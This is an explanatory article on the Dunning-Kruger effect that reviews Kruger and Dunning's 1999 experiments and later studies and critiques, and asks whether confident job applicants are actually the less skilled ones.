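# The Dunning-Kruger effect and whether self-rated skill runs opposite to actual skill among job applicants

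## Self-rated skill, measured skill and three claims about them

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who perform poorly at a task to overrate their performance, and to do so by a wider margin than people who perform well. It is named after the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who reported it in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) after testing Cornell University undergraduates on humour, logic and grammar. They also proposed a cause, which later researchers call the dual-burden account. On this account, the knowledge needed to do a task well is often the same knowledge needed to judge the result. Someone who does not know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences and not notice anything wrong when rereading them. Psychologists call such judgements about the quality of one's own thinking metacognition.

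Many people conclude from the Dunning-Kruger effect that confident job applicants are the weak ones, while able applicants hold back. This conclusion combines several claims that need different evidence. Telling them apart requires a few terms and some idea of where the numbers come from.

### How researchers collect self-ratings

Studies in this field compare self-rated skill, which is a person's own estimate of their ability or performance, with measured skill, which is their ability as shown by a test, a work sample or a record. Measured skill also contains some error, since a good candidate can have a bad day.

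A self-rating can be a score or a rank. Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2025) asked for both in *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*. Their 593 American respondents judged whether 18 headlines about cancer were accurate, then placed themselves against other Americans on a scale from 1 to 100, and then answered the question "How many do you think you got right?" The answer on the 100-point scale is a percentile rank, the percentage of a comparison group that a person outperforms. The average percentile rank across the whole group is 50.

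On average, respondents placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, which is too high for a group chosen to resemble the population. Yet the median respondent underestimated their score by one correct answer. A finding about ranks therefore cannot be treated as a finding about scores. The rank question was also harder to answer: 130 people chose "Don't know" and had to be left out of the comparison of ranks.

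The timing of a self-rating also matters. Kruger and Dunning asked their questions after the test, when students had seen the problems. *The role of math anxiety in U.S. adults' ability to metacognitively monitor their fraction arithmetic performance* (2026) reports that, in mathematics, researchers have found the Dunning-Kruger effect when people predict their performance but not when they judge it afterwards. A job applicant who ticks "advanced" on a form is more like someone making a prediction. Kruger and Dunning also asked about general ability separately from performance on the test, and application forms nearly always ask about general ability.

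### Names for the errors

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), distinguish the two kinds of overconfidence that matter most here. Overestimation is believing that one's score is higher than it is, as when a student thinks five answers out of ten were right but only three were. Overplacement is believing that one's rank among others is higher than it is, as when a student expects the best mark in the class but half the class did better. In the research that Moore and Healy review, people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks while believing they did worse than others, and to underestimate their scores on easy tasks while believing they did better than others.

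The better-than-average effect is the tendency of a group's members to rate themselves, on average, above the group's average. *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022) gives the example of drivers, most of whom think they drive better than average. Because the effect describes the whole group, it does not by itself show whether good or bad drivers misjudge their own skill more.

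Even this effect is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) relays an argument by the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra that a population of perfectly rational people can produce it. Suppose a driving test fails exactly the worst fifth of drivers. Drivers who know only that they passed each have a five-in-eight chance of being in the better half, so 80 per cent of all drivers can reasonably think they are probably better than the median driver. The same paper cites later experiments whose results do not fit this reasoning and look like real overconfidence, so the argument is a reason for caution with such data but does not explain all of them.

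A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities move together. Height and weight have a positive correlation because taller people tend to be heavier. A negative correlation means that one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. In *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* (2025), autistic employees and a comparison group attempted six reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. On average they overestimated their scores, believing they had solved 4.31 puzzles when they had solved 3.01, but their guesses still had a correlation of 0.38 with their scores. Squaring 0.38 gives the share of the variation in guesses that the scores account for, about 14 per cent. This correlation is fairly typical. *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a 2004 research review, describes the correlation between self-rated skill and performance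 in many domains as "moderate to meager".

Whenever two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other. This is called regression to the mean. McIntosh and Della Sala give the example of measuring the height and weight of 100 people. The 25 shortest will not all be among the 25 lightest, so as a group they rank higher for weight than for height. In the same way, the people with the lowest test scores will usually have self-ratings that are less extreme than their scores, whether or not there is a psychological cause. The main dispute in the field is how much of the Dunning-Kruger effect regression explains. Dunning maintained in an interview for Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026) that standard corrections for regression shrink the effect only a little, while McIntosh and Della Sala think regression produces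 the familiar graph.

### Three claims

With these terms, the popular conclusion about applicants comes apart into three statements:

- **Claim A:** low-skilled people overrate themselves more than others do.
- **Claim B:** highly skilled people underrate themselves.
- **Claim C:** among applicants, those who rate themselves higher are actually less skilled.

Claims A and B together describe the result researchers usually plot, in which self-ratings exceed measured skill most among low scorers and fall below it among high scorers. This result can be called "the Dunning-Kruger pattern". Whether the Dunning-Kruger effect itself includes underrating by skilled people depends on the definition. Dunning told Nautilus that it does not, and that the effect concerns people at the bottom who do not know they are there, and the mechanism behind their ignorance.

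Underrating by skilled people also has a different proposed cause. Dunning wrote in The Psychologist in 2022, in a reply to McIntosh and Della Sala, that experts underrate themselves relative to others because they overestimate what their peers know. This is a case of the false-consensus effect, people's assumption that others think or perform much as they do. If he is right, claim B is mostly about rank, because experts can know exactly how many answers they got right and still misjudge how unusual that score is.

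Claim C circulates in offices. Yarkoni (2010), in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn't*, quotes a business column that presents it as a truism about staff appraisals that the best employees are always the hardest on themselves and the worst can be relied on to think their work excellent. Unlike A and B, claim C is about order, so it requires the weaker person to give the higher self-rating. A large error by the weaker person isn't enough to show that.

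The table below shows the difference with an invented example. It lists four people's measured percentile ranks and two sets of self-ratings they might have given.

| Person | Measured rank | Self-rated rank, rising with skill | Error | Self-rated rank, falling with skill | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 10 | 55 | +45 | 75 | +65 |
| Ruth | 40 | 60 | +20 | 65 | +25 |
| Simon | 60 | 65 | +5 | 60 | 0 |
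| Tess | 90 | 75 | −15 | 55 | −35 |

With the rising self-ratings, Paul overrates himself by 45 points, far more than anyone else, so claim A holds. Tess underrates herself by 15, so claim B holds. But Tess's self-rating is still the highest and Paul's the lowest, and an employer who sorted the four by self-rating would put them in the right order, so claim C is false. With the falling self-ratings, claims A and B also hold, but the order is reversed, so claim C is true. Claims A and B can therefore both be true whether or not claim C is.

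The two cases differ in slope. From Paul to Tess, measured rank climbs 80 points. If self-ratings start high enough and climb slowly enough, the gap between self-rating and skill will shrink along the way and eventually turn negative. Even flat self-ratings will produce claim A, but claim C requires them to fall as skill rises. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, describe an earlier survey in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19 and rated their own knowledge. The bottom quarter averaged around 35 per cent on the quiz and the top quarter around 55, and people at every level rated themselves at about 7 out of 10. The least informed overrated themselves most, but the self-ratings did not show who knew more.

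Most evidence from people who are not applying for anything looks like the rising column, or a flatter version of it. Self-ratings and scores correlated positively in each of Kruger and Dunning's four studies, though some of the correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero. In the cancer-headline survey by Lyons and colleagues, the lowest-scoring quarter put themselves at the 60th percentile on average, the two middle quarters rated themselves about the same, and the top quarter put themselves at the 71st. In their own study, McIntosh and colleagues asked 537 British adults how confident they were in each answer on a knowledge test, rather than asking for an overall self-rating, and found that average confidence rose with knowledge.

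### The popular curve and the published graph

Many people first meet the effect in a drawing that seems to prove claim C. It plots confidence against competence. Confidence rises steeply to a peak among near-beginners, often labelled "Mount Stupid", then falls sharply and climbs slowly towards expertise. McIntosh and Della Sala print this drawing beside a graph from the 1999 paper and call the peak an artistic invention with no data behind it. Learning and the Brain's *Unbearable Irony*, a blog post for teachers, describes its writer's surprise at finding a different graph in the paper, yet reproduces a version of the drawing that credits Kruger and Dunning. A similar curve may have reached the journals. *Development of general expertise factor and analysis of its relation to decision-making* (2026) places groups of gymnastics coaches along a "Dunning–Kruger effect curve" according to their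 expertise.

For their published graphs, Kruger and Dunning sorted the students in each study into quarters by test score and drew lines across the four groups. One line shows the average percentile rank that each quarter achieved. It rises steeply whatever the test measures, because the students were sorted by score. As Scientific American explains, people in the bottom quarter do better than 12.5 per cent of the group on average. The top quarter must likewise average about 87.5.

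Only the other line, which shows the rank that students believed they had reached, contains information about self-knowledge. It stays well above 50 and rises gently. On one logic test, the lowest quarter guessed that they had beaten 62 per cent of their classmates, and the highest quarter guessed 68. The line has no peak among beginners. The graphs also compare different students who took the same test, whereas the drawing purports to follow a person from novice to expert.

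Yarkoni correctly read one of these graphs years ago as showing that "incompetent people think they're much better than they actually are". They can do this and still rate themselves lower than skilled people rate themselves. Kruger and Dunning never claimed otherwise, and they remarked that the bottom quarter had "an inkling" of being less talented than the top. Their introduction may have added to the confusion, though, by quoting Darwin's line that "ignorance more frequently begets confidence than does knowledge", which is close to claim C and describes their data poorly.

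### Why the difference matters in hiring

An employer reading an application knows the applicant's self-rating and wants to know their skill. Only claim C bears directly on this problem, because claims A and B describe how far off self-ratings are among people whose skill has already been tested. Marking applicants down for confidence helps if claim C is true, but if self-ratings rise even slightly with skill, an employer who does this will tend to reject the better applicants. With a correlation as low as 0.38, two applicants with identical self-ratings can still differ a great deal in ability, and *Flawed Self-Assessment* notes that other people's predictions of how someone will perform are at times more accurate than the person's own.

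Studies of students and survey panels cannot settle claim C for applicants. An applicant pool includes only the people who chose to apply for a role, not everyone who could do it. A relation that holds in the general population can weaken or even reverse in a self-selected group like this.

A person's decision to apply depends on how their self-rated skill compares with the bar, the level of skill they believe the role needs. The four people in the table rank themselves in the correct order, but they can still make mistakes about whether to apply. If they all believe a job needs someone at the 80th percentile, none will apply, and the employer loses Tess, who is at the 90th. If they believe the bar is at the 50th, all four will apply, including Paul and Ruth, who fall short of it. So a capable person's doubts can be misplaced, but doubt is not a sign of hidden ability. Paul rates himself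 lower than Tess rates herself, and he is in fact less skilled.

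## The 1999 Cornell experiments on humour, logic and grammar

In Kruger and Dunning's four experiments, students took short tests for course credit and then estimated how well they had done. The popular belief about confident job applicants goes back to these experiments, although none of the students was applying for a job.

### The dual-burden account and its predictions

Earlier researchers had found that beginners at physics, chess and tennis are worse than experts at judging, for example, which problems are hard or which shots have succeeded. Kruger and Dunning added that people usually choose the answer that seems most reasonable to them, so someone who does not notice a mistake will assume the answer was right. A person who makes many mistakes and notices few of them will therefore overestimate how well they did on a test. By "incompetent" they meant only less competent than one's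 peers at the task in question, and they made no claim about people who are bad at everything.

They drew four predictions from this dual-burden account:

1. Low scorers will overrate their ability and performance far more than high scorers do.
2. Low scorers will be worse at telling good answers from bad ones, in their own work and in other people's.
3. Low scorers will learn little about their own standing from seeing other people's work.
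4. Low scorers will see their mistakes once someone teaches them the skill, although by then they will no longer lack it.

All four studies tested the first prediction. The grading exercise in the third study and the training in the fourth tested the others.

### The four tests

In the first study, on humour, eight professional comedians rated 30 jokes from 1 to 11 for funniness, and Kruger and Dunning dropped one comedian whose ratings did not agree with the rest. Then 65 students rated the same jokes and were scored on how closely their ratings matched the comedians'. The students also estimated their percentile rank in "ability to recognize what's funny" compared with the average Cornell student, and on average they put themselves at the 66th percentile. The 16 students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 58th, while the top quarter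 placed themselves too low. The correlation between self-rating and score was 0.39.

Kruger and Dunning acknowledged that humour is partly a matter of taste, so the other studies used questions with definite answers. In the second study, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the American law school admission test. In the third, 84 students read 20 sentences, each with an underlined phrase, and decided whether the phrase was grammatical or which of four rewordings should replace it.

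In the fourth study, 140 students attempted ten versions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. One version had four cards, marked A, 7, B and 4, and the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. Students had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A, which might have an even number on its back, and 4, which might have a vowel. Turning over the 7 doesn't help, though it is tempting, because the rule allows any letter behind an odd number.

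After each of these three tests, students estimated the rank of their general ability, the rank of their test score and the number of questions they had got right. The table gives the averages for the bottom and top quarters.

| Test | Quarter | Actual rank | Self-rated ability (rank) | Self-rated test rank | Actual score | Guessed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 20 questions | Bottom | 12 | 68 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
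| | Top | 86 | 74 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar, 20 questions | Bottom | 10 | 67 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| | Top | 89 | 72 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Card puzzles, 10 questions | Bottom | 13 | 55 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| | Top | 90 | 76 | 79 | 10.0 | 8.9 |

The weakest students overrated themselves by a wide margin on every measure. The gap was most striking on the card puzzles, where students in the bottom quarter solved almost none but thought they had solved more than half. The top quarter consistently underrated their rank. They also guessed their scores too low on both logic tests, but were about right on grammar.

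The bottom quarter always gave themselves lower ranks than the top quarter did. The paper's closest result to claim C, that people with higher self-ratings are less skilled, comes from the first logic test, where the weakest 11 students guessed an average score of 14.2 and the strongest 13 guessed 14.0. A difference of 0.2 is too small to matter in groups this size, but these guesses would have been useless for telling the two groups apart.

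The correlations between self-ratings and test scores varied a great deal. On the first logic test they ran from 0.05 to 0.19, and none was distinguishable from zero. On the card puzzles they were 0.50 for the guessed score, 0.40 for the test rank and 0.38 for general ability. The grammar test had the widest spread, with 0.54 for the guessed score, 0.19 for the test rank and 0.14 for general ability. Squaring these correlations shows that grammar scores accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in guessed scores but only 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of general ability, the kind of rating that employers ask for on application forms.

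### Grading other people's answers

Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter back to the laboratory, and all of them came. Each graded five tests by other students. They knew that these five tests had the same average score and spread of scores as the whole set.

The top group graded more accurately. The average correlation between their grades and the true scores was 0.66, against 0.37 for the bottom group. Over the five tests, the bottom group's grades were off by a total of 17.4 questions and the top group's by 9.2. This supports the second prediction but is not very surprising, because grading a grammar test requires the same knowledge as taking it. The bottom group had answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and had to grade without an answer key.

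The students then looked at their own tests again and gave new self-ratings. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) reports that the top group raised the average rank they gave their test from 69.5 to 79.7 and their grammatical ability from 71.6 to 77.2. They did not change their estimates of their scores, which fits the view that they had misjudged their classmates rather than themselves. The bottom group raised their average test rank from 60.5 to 65.4 and lowered their ability rating from 66.8 to 63.2, but neither change was statistically significant. As the third prediction requires, seeing better work had not taught them where they stood.

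The same difficulty may help explain why students still misjudged their grammar and logic after years of marked homework. Kruger and Dunning also suggest that people misjudge themselves because they seldom hear frank criticism and because a failure can have many causes. Someone who succeeds probably had skill, effort and some luck, but lacking any one of these is enough to fail, so a person who lacks skill can always blame effort or luck. A job applicant who is rejected without explanation is in much the same position.

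### What training did to the weakest students

The fourth study included the strongest test of the account. After the card puzzles and the first self-ratings, a random half of the 140 students worked through a short packet on how to solve such problems. The other half spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong and rated themselves again.

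In the bottom quarter, the 19 trained students sharply lowered their self-ratings. The rank they gave their test fell from 51 to 32, their guessed score from 5.3 to 1.0, and their ability rating from 55 to 44. They still overrated their rank, but the error in their guessed score was no longer statistically significant. The 18 untrained students left their ranks at 55 and raised their guessed score from 5.8 to 6.3. In the top quarter, trained students raised their test rank from 78 to 87, presumably because the packet had confirmed that their method was right.

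The weak students readily admitted how badly they had done once they could see it, so it is unlikely that they had known all along and were saving face. The random assignment also means that the training caused the change. The experiment shows that people can judge their answers better after learning how to find the right ones, but not how much of the original overrating came from lacking that skill.

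Kruger and Dunning tried to show this with a statistical analysis. They measured metacognition by how many of their own answers students correctly judged to be right or wrong, and found that it predicted overrating even when they held test scores constant. But among the weakest students, this measure and overrating are almost the same thing. If nearly all of a student's answers are wrong, almost every answer the student marks as right is a marking error and also adds a point to the guessed score. Untrained students in the bottom quarter judged 3.5 of their ten answers correctly, which implies that they thought about 6.5 were right, and their average guessed score was 6.3. The analysis was therefore almost certain to find a link in this group. Later researchers have tested the causal step more directly. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths found some support for it in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger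 effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, while *Skill and self-knowledge* reports a refutation.

A later look at the card puzzles suggests that the most confident weak students tended to have a wrong method rather than no method. Dunning reports that eight students applied the same mistaken rule to all ten puzzles and got every one wrong, but guessed on average that they had solved 8.3. The 28 students who got everything right guessed 8.9. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) gives a financial example. Asked what £100 will be worth after 20 years at 5 per cent compound interest (the right answer is £265), some people confidently answer £200 because they add £5 a year. People without such a theory are more aware that they do not know.

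### How far the design supports the conclusions

The best-known figures come from small groups. In the first three studies, the bottom and top quarters for which Kruger and Dunning report numbers contained between 11 and 19 people. The overrating at the bottom was still large enough to see clearly, and it recurred in every study, but the groups were too small to show exactly how large it was or whether self-ratings rise slightly with skill or not at all. All the participants attended one selective university and compared themselves with fellow students there. They received no reward or penalty based on the accuracy of their self-ratings.

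Kruger and Dunning also limited their account to tasks where knowing about the task and being able to do it are nearly the same, as in grammar or logic. It doesn't cover dunking a basketball, for example, because a coach can understand the game thoroughly and still know that they can't dunk. People also need enough knowledge to come up with an answer that seems plausible to them. Hardly anyone who knows no Slovenian thinks they can translate Slovenian proverbs. The account therefore predicts the most overrating among applicants who know a little of what a job requires, and much less among those who know nothing. Kruger and Dunning said their analysis could not explain why students outside the bottom quarter also overrated their ability, by about 6 points on average.

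Kruger and Dunning raised the objection about regression to the mean themselves, and conceded that an imperfect correlation "virtually guarantees" some overrating at the bottom. Their first answer was that if regression were the full explanation, the bottom and top quarters should have been wrong by similar amounts, but the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large. This argument is weak, because the students as a group placed themselves well above the 50th percentile, and ratings that regress towards a figure in the 60s will be further off for the bottom quarter than for the top. Krueger (not the Kruger of the 1999 paper) and Mueller made this point in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). The second answer, the training study, is much better, because regression gives no reason for self-ratings to change when students learn something after the test.

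### Exams, debates and money for accuracy

Nine years later, *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) addressed several of these weaknesses through five new studies and a reanalysis of older data. Kruger and Dunning were both co-authors, so this was not an independent test of their account.

In the first study, 124 of the 238 students in a psychology course estimated their results as they handed in an exam marked out of 40. On average, the bottom quarter were at the 15th percentile but thought they were at the 61st, and they scored 22.2 but guessed 30.4. The top quarter were at the 87th percentile but guessed the 73rd. So the pattern also appears with a real exam that affects students' grades.

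Ehrlinger and colleagues then estimated how much of the overrating came from luck on the day. Students' ranks on this exam and on another five weeks later correlated at 0.52, which indicates that chance affected the results a good deal. The standard correction divides the slope of the self-ratings by this figure, nearly doubling it. But the original slope was so shallow that the correction took only about 5 points off the bottom quarter's overrating of 49. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, reply that this removes only the part of regression to the mean that comes from errors in the test, since even two perfectly measured quantities regress if they are imperfectly correlated.

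The second study took place at a debating tournament at Cornell. Teams debated six preliminary rounds without learning who had won, and after each round 58 of the 108 debaters estimated how they had done. Debaters in the bottom quarter thought they had won 59 per cent of their rounds but had won 22 per cent. Those in the top quarter also overrated themselves, thinking they had won 95 per cent when they had won 77 per cent. Winning teams met other winning teams in the next round, which probably made it harder for the best debaters to win. The top quarter guessed the scores judges gave them almost exactly, estimating 26.5 and receiving 26.4, while the bottom quarter estimated 24.9 and received 23.8.

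These debaters are closer to job applicants than the students in the 1999 studies, because they had chosen to compete, had experience, and were being assessed by a judge. Their self-ratings also separated the strong from the weak much better than the logic students' self-ratings had. Anyone picking a team would have done well to choose the debaters who expected to win more often.

The third study took place at a shooting competition at a gun club. Ehrlinger and colleagues wanted people from outside a university, because students may have good reason to think themselves clever but forget that their classmates are clever too. The 46 participants, who had used firearms for 34.5 years on average, took a ten-question test of gun knowledge and safety. The bottom quarter scored at the 11th percentile but put themselves at the 64th, while the top quarter scored at the 87th but put themselves at the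 61.5th. This time the weakest group gave themselves the higher rank, as claim C requires. The evidence is weak, though, because the bottom group contained only about eight people, and Ehrlinger and colleagues suspected that some participants had confused a high percentile with a high placing. Two people each guessed that they had nine of the ten answers right, but one claimed a rank near the top and the other a rank near the bottom.

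This study also offered half the participants $10 if their average confidence in their answers came within 5 per cent of their actual score. The offer did not make their self-assessments more accurate. In the fourth study, 57 undergraduates took a 20-question logic test, and some then learned that they could win $100 for guessing their score exactly, or a smaller prize for coming close. The experimenter showed them the banknotes. Nobody won the $100, and only two people won the smaller prize. Students in the bottom quarter still guessed that they had answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly, when the true figure was 41 per cent.

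The fifth study replaced money with the prospect of an interview. Before a logic test, some of its 42 students learned that a professor would question them about their reasons for each answer. These students rated themselves higher than the others did, and expecting the interview made weak students overrate their rank even more. This small study does not support the idea that job candidates will describe themselves more cautiously when they expect someone to question them.

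The incentive studies count against the idea that people merely exaggerate to look good, but they are too small to rule out a modest improvement in the accuracy of self-ratings. The fourth study had only 16 people in its bottom quarter, split between those who could win money and those who could not. The failure of incentives also fits more than one explanation, since money cannot help people who lack the information to judge themselves, whatever the reason they lack it.

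### Mistakes about scores and mistakes about ranks

Ehrlinger and colleagues reanalysed the exam study and the three 1999 studies in which students had guessed both their own score and the average score, to find out why students misjudged their ranks. They calculated how much weight students gave to each guess when choosing a rank, then recalculated the ranks with the true figures in place of the guesses. If students in the bottom quarter had known their own scores, their average self-rated test rank would have fallen from 58 to 28, much nearer to the true 13. If they had known only the average score, it would have risen to 63. For the top quarter, whose true rank was 88, knowing either figure would have raised the self-rated rank from 74 to about 80. The weakest students therefore misjudged their ranks mainly because they misjudged their own scores, as Kruger and Dunning had said.

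The weakest students had some sense of being worse than others, although the ranks they gave themselves did not reflect it. In all four studies, they guessed that they had scored slightly below the average student. Across the studies, they thought they had answered 66 per cent of the questions correctly and that the average student had answered 70 per cent. Yet they also placed themselves above the 50th percentile. The true scores were 33 and 61 per cent, so they still had little idea of how far behind they were.

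In all five of the 2008 studies, people judged a performance they had just given. They did not describe a skill in advance, as an applicant does on a form, and none of the studies compared applicants with non-applicants.

### How Dunning describes the effect now

Dunning and his critics disagree partly about what "the Dunning-Kruger effect" refers to. In his 2022 reply, Dunning argued that the effect is real whatever produces it, because people at the bottom misjudge themselves either way. McIntosh and Della Sala objected that he sometimes used the name for the pattern in the data and sometimes for the dual-burden account of it. In the July 2026 interview with Nautilus, Dunning included both in his definition. The familiar graph alone cannot establish the effect under that definition, because it shows the pattern but not its cause.

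He still thinks the effect is most worrying where the skills for doing a task and judging it overlap, as in logic, and less so in sport, where a golfer can see the ball land in the trees. He now also warns about people who have never seen really good work. He thought he was a pretty good cellist until he heard a recording by Jacqueline du Pré. He regrets that people use "Dunning-Kruger" as an insult, because he thinks everyone has areas of incompetence and the paper was meant to prompt self-reflection.

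He told Nautilus that his recent research found experts are better than novices at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones, but are even more confident than novices when they are wrong. An interviewer therefore cannot assume that a candidate who gives a wrong answer with great confidence is a beginner.

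## The same graph from random numbers

Kruger and Dunning took their graphs as a sign that unskilled people have particular difficulty judging themselves. Critics answer that the same kind of graph appears whenever self-ratings are only loosely related to skill, even if everyone is equally bad at self-assessment.

Eric Gaze, who directs a quantitative reasoning programme at Bowdoin College, described a simple demonstration in Social Science Space (2023). He and his colleagues invented 1,154 people, gave each a random test score and a random self-rated percentile rank, and sorted them into quarters by score, as Kruger and Dunning had done. The bottom quarter's actual ranks always average 12.5, but their self-ratings average 50 because they are random. The bottom quarter therefore overrate themselves by 37.5 points, and the top quarter underrate themselves by the same amount.

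Unlike random numbers, real self-ratings usually rise a little with skill and often average well above 50. A straight line can represent both features.

### A line that produces the pattern

Let A be a person's actual percentile rank, and suppose that people at rank A give themselves an average rank of

m + b(A − 50)

Here m is the average self-rating of the whole group, and b is the number of points by which self-ratings rise for each extra point of actual rank. With m = 50 and b = 1, self-ratings would be right on average at every level of skill. If instead m = 65 and b = 0.2, the bottom quarter, whose average rank is 12.5, rate themselves at 65 + 0.2 × (−37.5) = 57.5, which is 45 points too high. The top quarter, whose average rank is 87.5, rate themselves at 72.5, which is 15 points too low. These self-ratings are close to those on the first logic test of 1999.

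To see why the error shrinks, subtract the actual rank from the self-rating:

error = m + b(A − 50) − A = (m − 50) − (1 − b)(A − 50)

The term m − 50 is the same for everyone. When b is below 1, the subtracted term (1 − b)(A − 50) grows with A, so the error must fall as skill rises. With b = 0.2, it falls by 0.8 points for each point of rank, or 60 points between the average of the bottom quarter and the average of the top quarter. The error reaches zero at about the 69th percentile, and people above that rank underrate themselves.

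The calculation uses the same m and b for everyone, so it includes no flaw specific to unskilled people. The table shows the effect of each number.

| Assumption | m | b | Bottom quarter's self-rating | Error | Top quarter's self-rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate self-ratings | 50 | 1 | 12.5 | 0 | 87.5 | 0 |
| Random self-ratings | 50 | 0 | 50 | +37.5 | 50 | −37.5 |
| Weak self-knowledge | 50 | 0.2 | 42.5 | +30 | 57.5 | −30 |
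| Weak self-knowledge and general overrating | 65 | 0.2 | 57.5 | +45 | 72.5 | −15 |

The last row corresponds to how Krueger and Mueller explained the lopsided errors found in 1999 in their paper *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* In their replication, the lopsidedness disappeared when they removed either the regression effect or the better-than-average effect. They also tested several variables that might have explained the link between low scores and overrating, as poor metacognition is supposed to do, and found no evidence that any of them did. Dunning complained in The Psychologist that critics cite this paper but ignore the reply he and Kruger published immediately after it in the same journal.

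### Why the line is so shallow

Error in the test is one reason the graph shows weak performers overrating themselves. A test score reflects both skill and luck, and the usual analysis uses it twice, first to decide who is weak and then to decide who has overrated themselves, which McIntosh and Della Sala call "double dipping". Suppose a student who normally gets 14 questions right out of 20 predicts 14. On an unlucky day the student gets 11 and appears weak and overconfident, and on a lucky day gets 17 and appears strong and modest. Sorting people by score puts many of the unlucky ones in the bottom quarter, so some overrating would appear there even if everyone knew their own ability perfectly.

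Noise in self-ratings is another, less direct reason. If people's guesses were simply scattered above and below the truth, the errors would average out and b would still be 1. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, point out that many writers confuse an imperfect correlation with a slope below 1. The slope b equals the correlation times the spread of self-ratings divided by the spread of scores. It can therefore be 1 in noisy data if self-ratings are spread widely enough. It can also be below 1 when the correlation is perfect, if self-ratings are less spread out than scores.

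In practice, people's guesses about their own skill are usually bunched together, which can be sensible. Someone who has never compared their grammar with anyone else's has no better guess than the middle. If that person is at the 10th percentile, guessing 50 is a large error but not a failure of reasoning. *You're probably overestimating how well you understand*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the same point from simulations by the website Clearer Thinking, that guesses closer to the average than the truth may be rational when people have little evidence about their skill, and irrational if they keep making them when they have plenty.

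The better-than-average effect raises m, which lifts the whole line by the same amount without making it shallower. Magnus and Peresetsky cite a survey in which 42 per cent of engineers put their work in the top 5 per cent. The upward shift makes the errors at the bottom larger and, up to a point, those at the top smaller. Researchers call imprecise self-ratings combined with a general upward shift the noise-plus-bias model.

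The pattern can appear without the upward shift. In *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) asked 425 people to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a brick or a car tyre, and judges rated the answers. Before starting, participants rated themselves on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant having more creative ideas than everybody else. The average was 45, so as a group they slightly underrated themselves. The correlation between these self-ratings and their actual rank was 0.20. The self-ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 18.2, against 28.9 for the ranks. This gives b = 0.20 × 18.2 / 28.9, or about 0.13. The line then puts the bottom quarter's self-rating near 40, about 28 points too high, and the top quarter's near 50, about 38 points too low.

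### The ends of the scale

Self-ratings cannot go below 0 or above 100. Magnus and Peresetsky credit the economists Krajč and Ortmann with noticing that students in the bottom quarter can only err by placing themselves in a higher quarter, and students in the top quarter by placing themselves in a lower one. The blog Replication Index makes a similar point about single questions: people who have answered everything correctly can misjudge their answers only by doubting a right one.

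Magnus and Peresetsky tried to explain the whole pattern in this way. Their data came from 665 economics students in Moscow who took a two-part statistics exam between 2016 and 2019. After the first part, students predicted their grade out of 100 for the whole exam, and those who came within 3 points earned a bonus point. On average, students predicted 38.6 and received 39.8, so they were not overconfident as a group.

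In the simplest version of the model, each student predicts their true grade plus or minus a random error, but reports 0 if the result is below 0 and 100 if it is above 100. Students whose true grade is 95 can overestimate it by at most 5 points but underestimate it by much more, so their average prediction falls below 95. The opposite happens near 0. Because no student actually predicts 0 or 100, Magnus and Peresetsky then let students whose result is outside the scale report a random grade somewhat inside it. The resulting curve is S-shaped, with weak students predicting too high and strong students too low. Magnus and Peresetsky describe its fit to the data as near-perfect and conclude that there is "no need for a psychological explanation".

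Magnus and Peresetsky's model matches the average prediction at each grade only if it assumes much larger random errors than the students made. When they estimated the random error from the individual predictions, its standard deviation was 12.7 points. A student with a grade of 40 would then be more than three standard deviations above the floor, so the floor could hardly affect their prediction. This version followed the observed curve well among weak students but not among strong ones, and only 14 per cent of the grades were above 60. To match the whole curve, they had to raise the standard deviation to 29.6 points, although the students' actual predictions missed their grades with a standard deviation of only 13. The ends of the scale probably matter for people near them, but do not explain the errors of people in the middle.

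### How much of the pattern is luck on the test

Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, worked out exactly what test error does when people predict their scores in advance. In the notation used here, their result is that

measured b = true b × reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that comes from skill. If half of the variation is luck, people who know their own skill perfectly, with a true b of 1, will appear to have a b of 0.5. Their apparent overestimation will fall by half a point for each extra point they score, although skill and overconfidence are unrelated.

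This formula also shows when test error cannot be the full explanation. Test error alone can turn a true slope of 1 into a measured slope of 0.2 only if the test's reliability is as low as 0.2. Some tests are that unreliable. Feld and colleagues report that people's scores on two occasions correlated at 0.17 on the hard test Krueger and Mueller used, and at 0.56 on the easy one.

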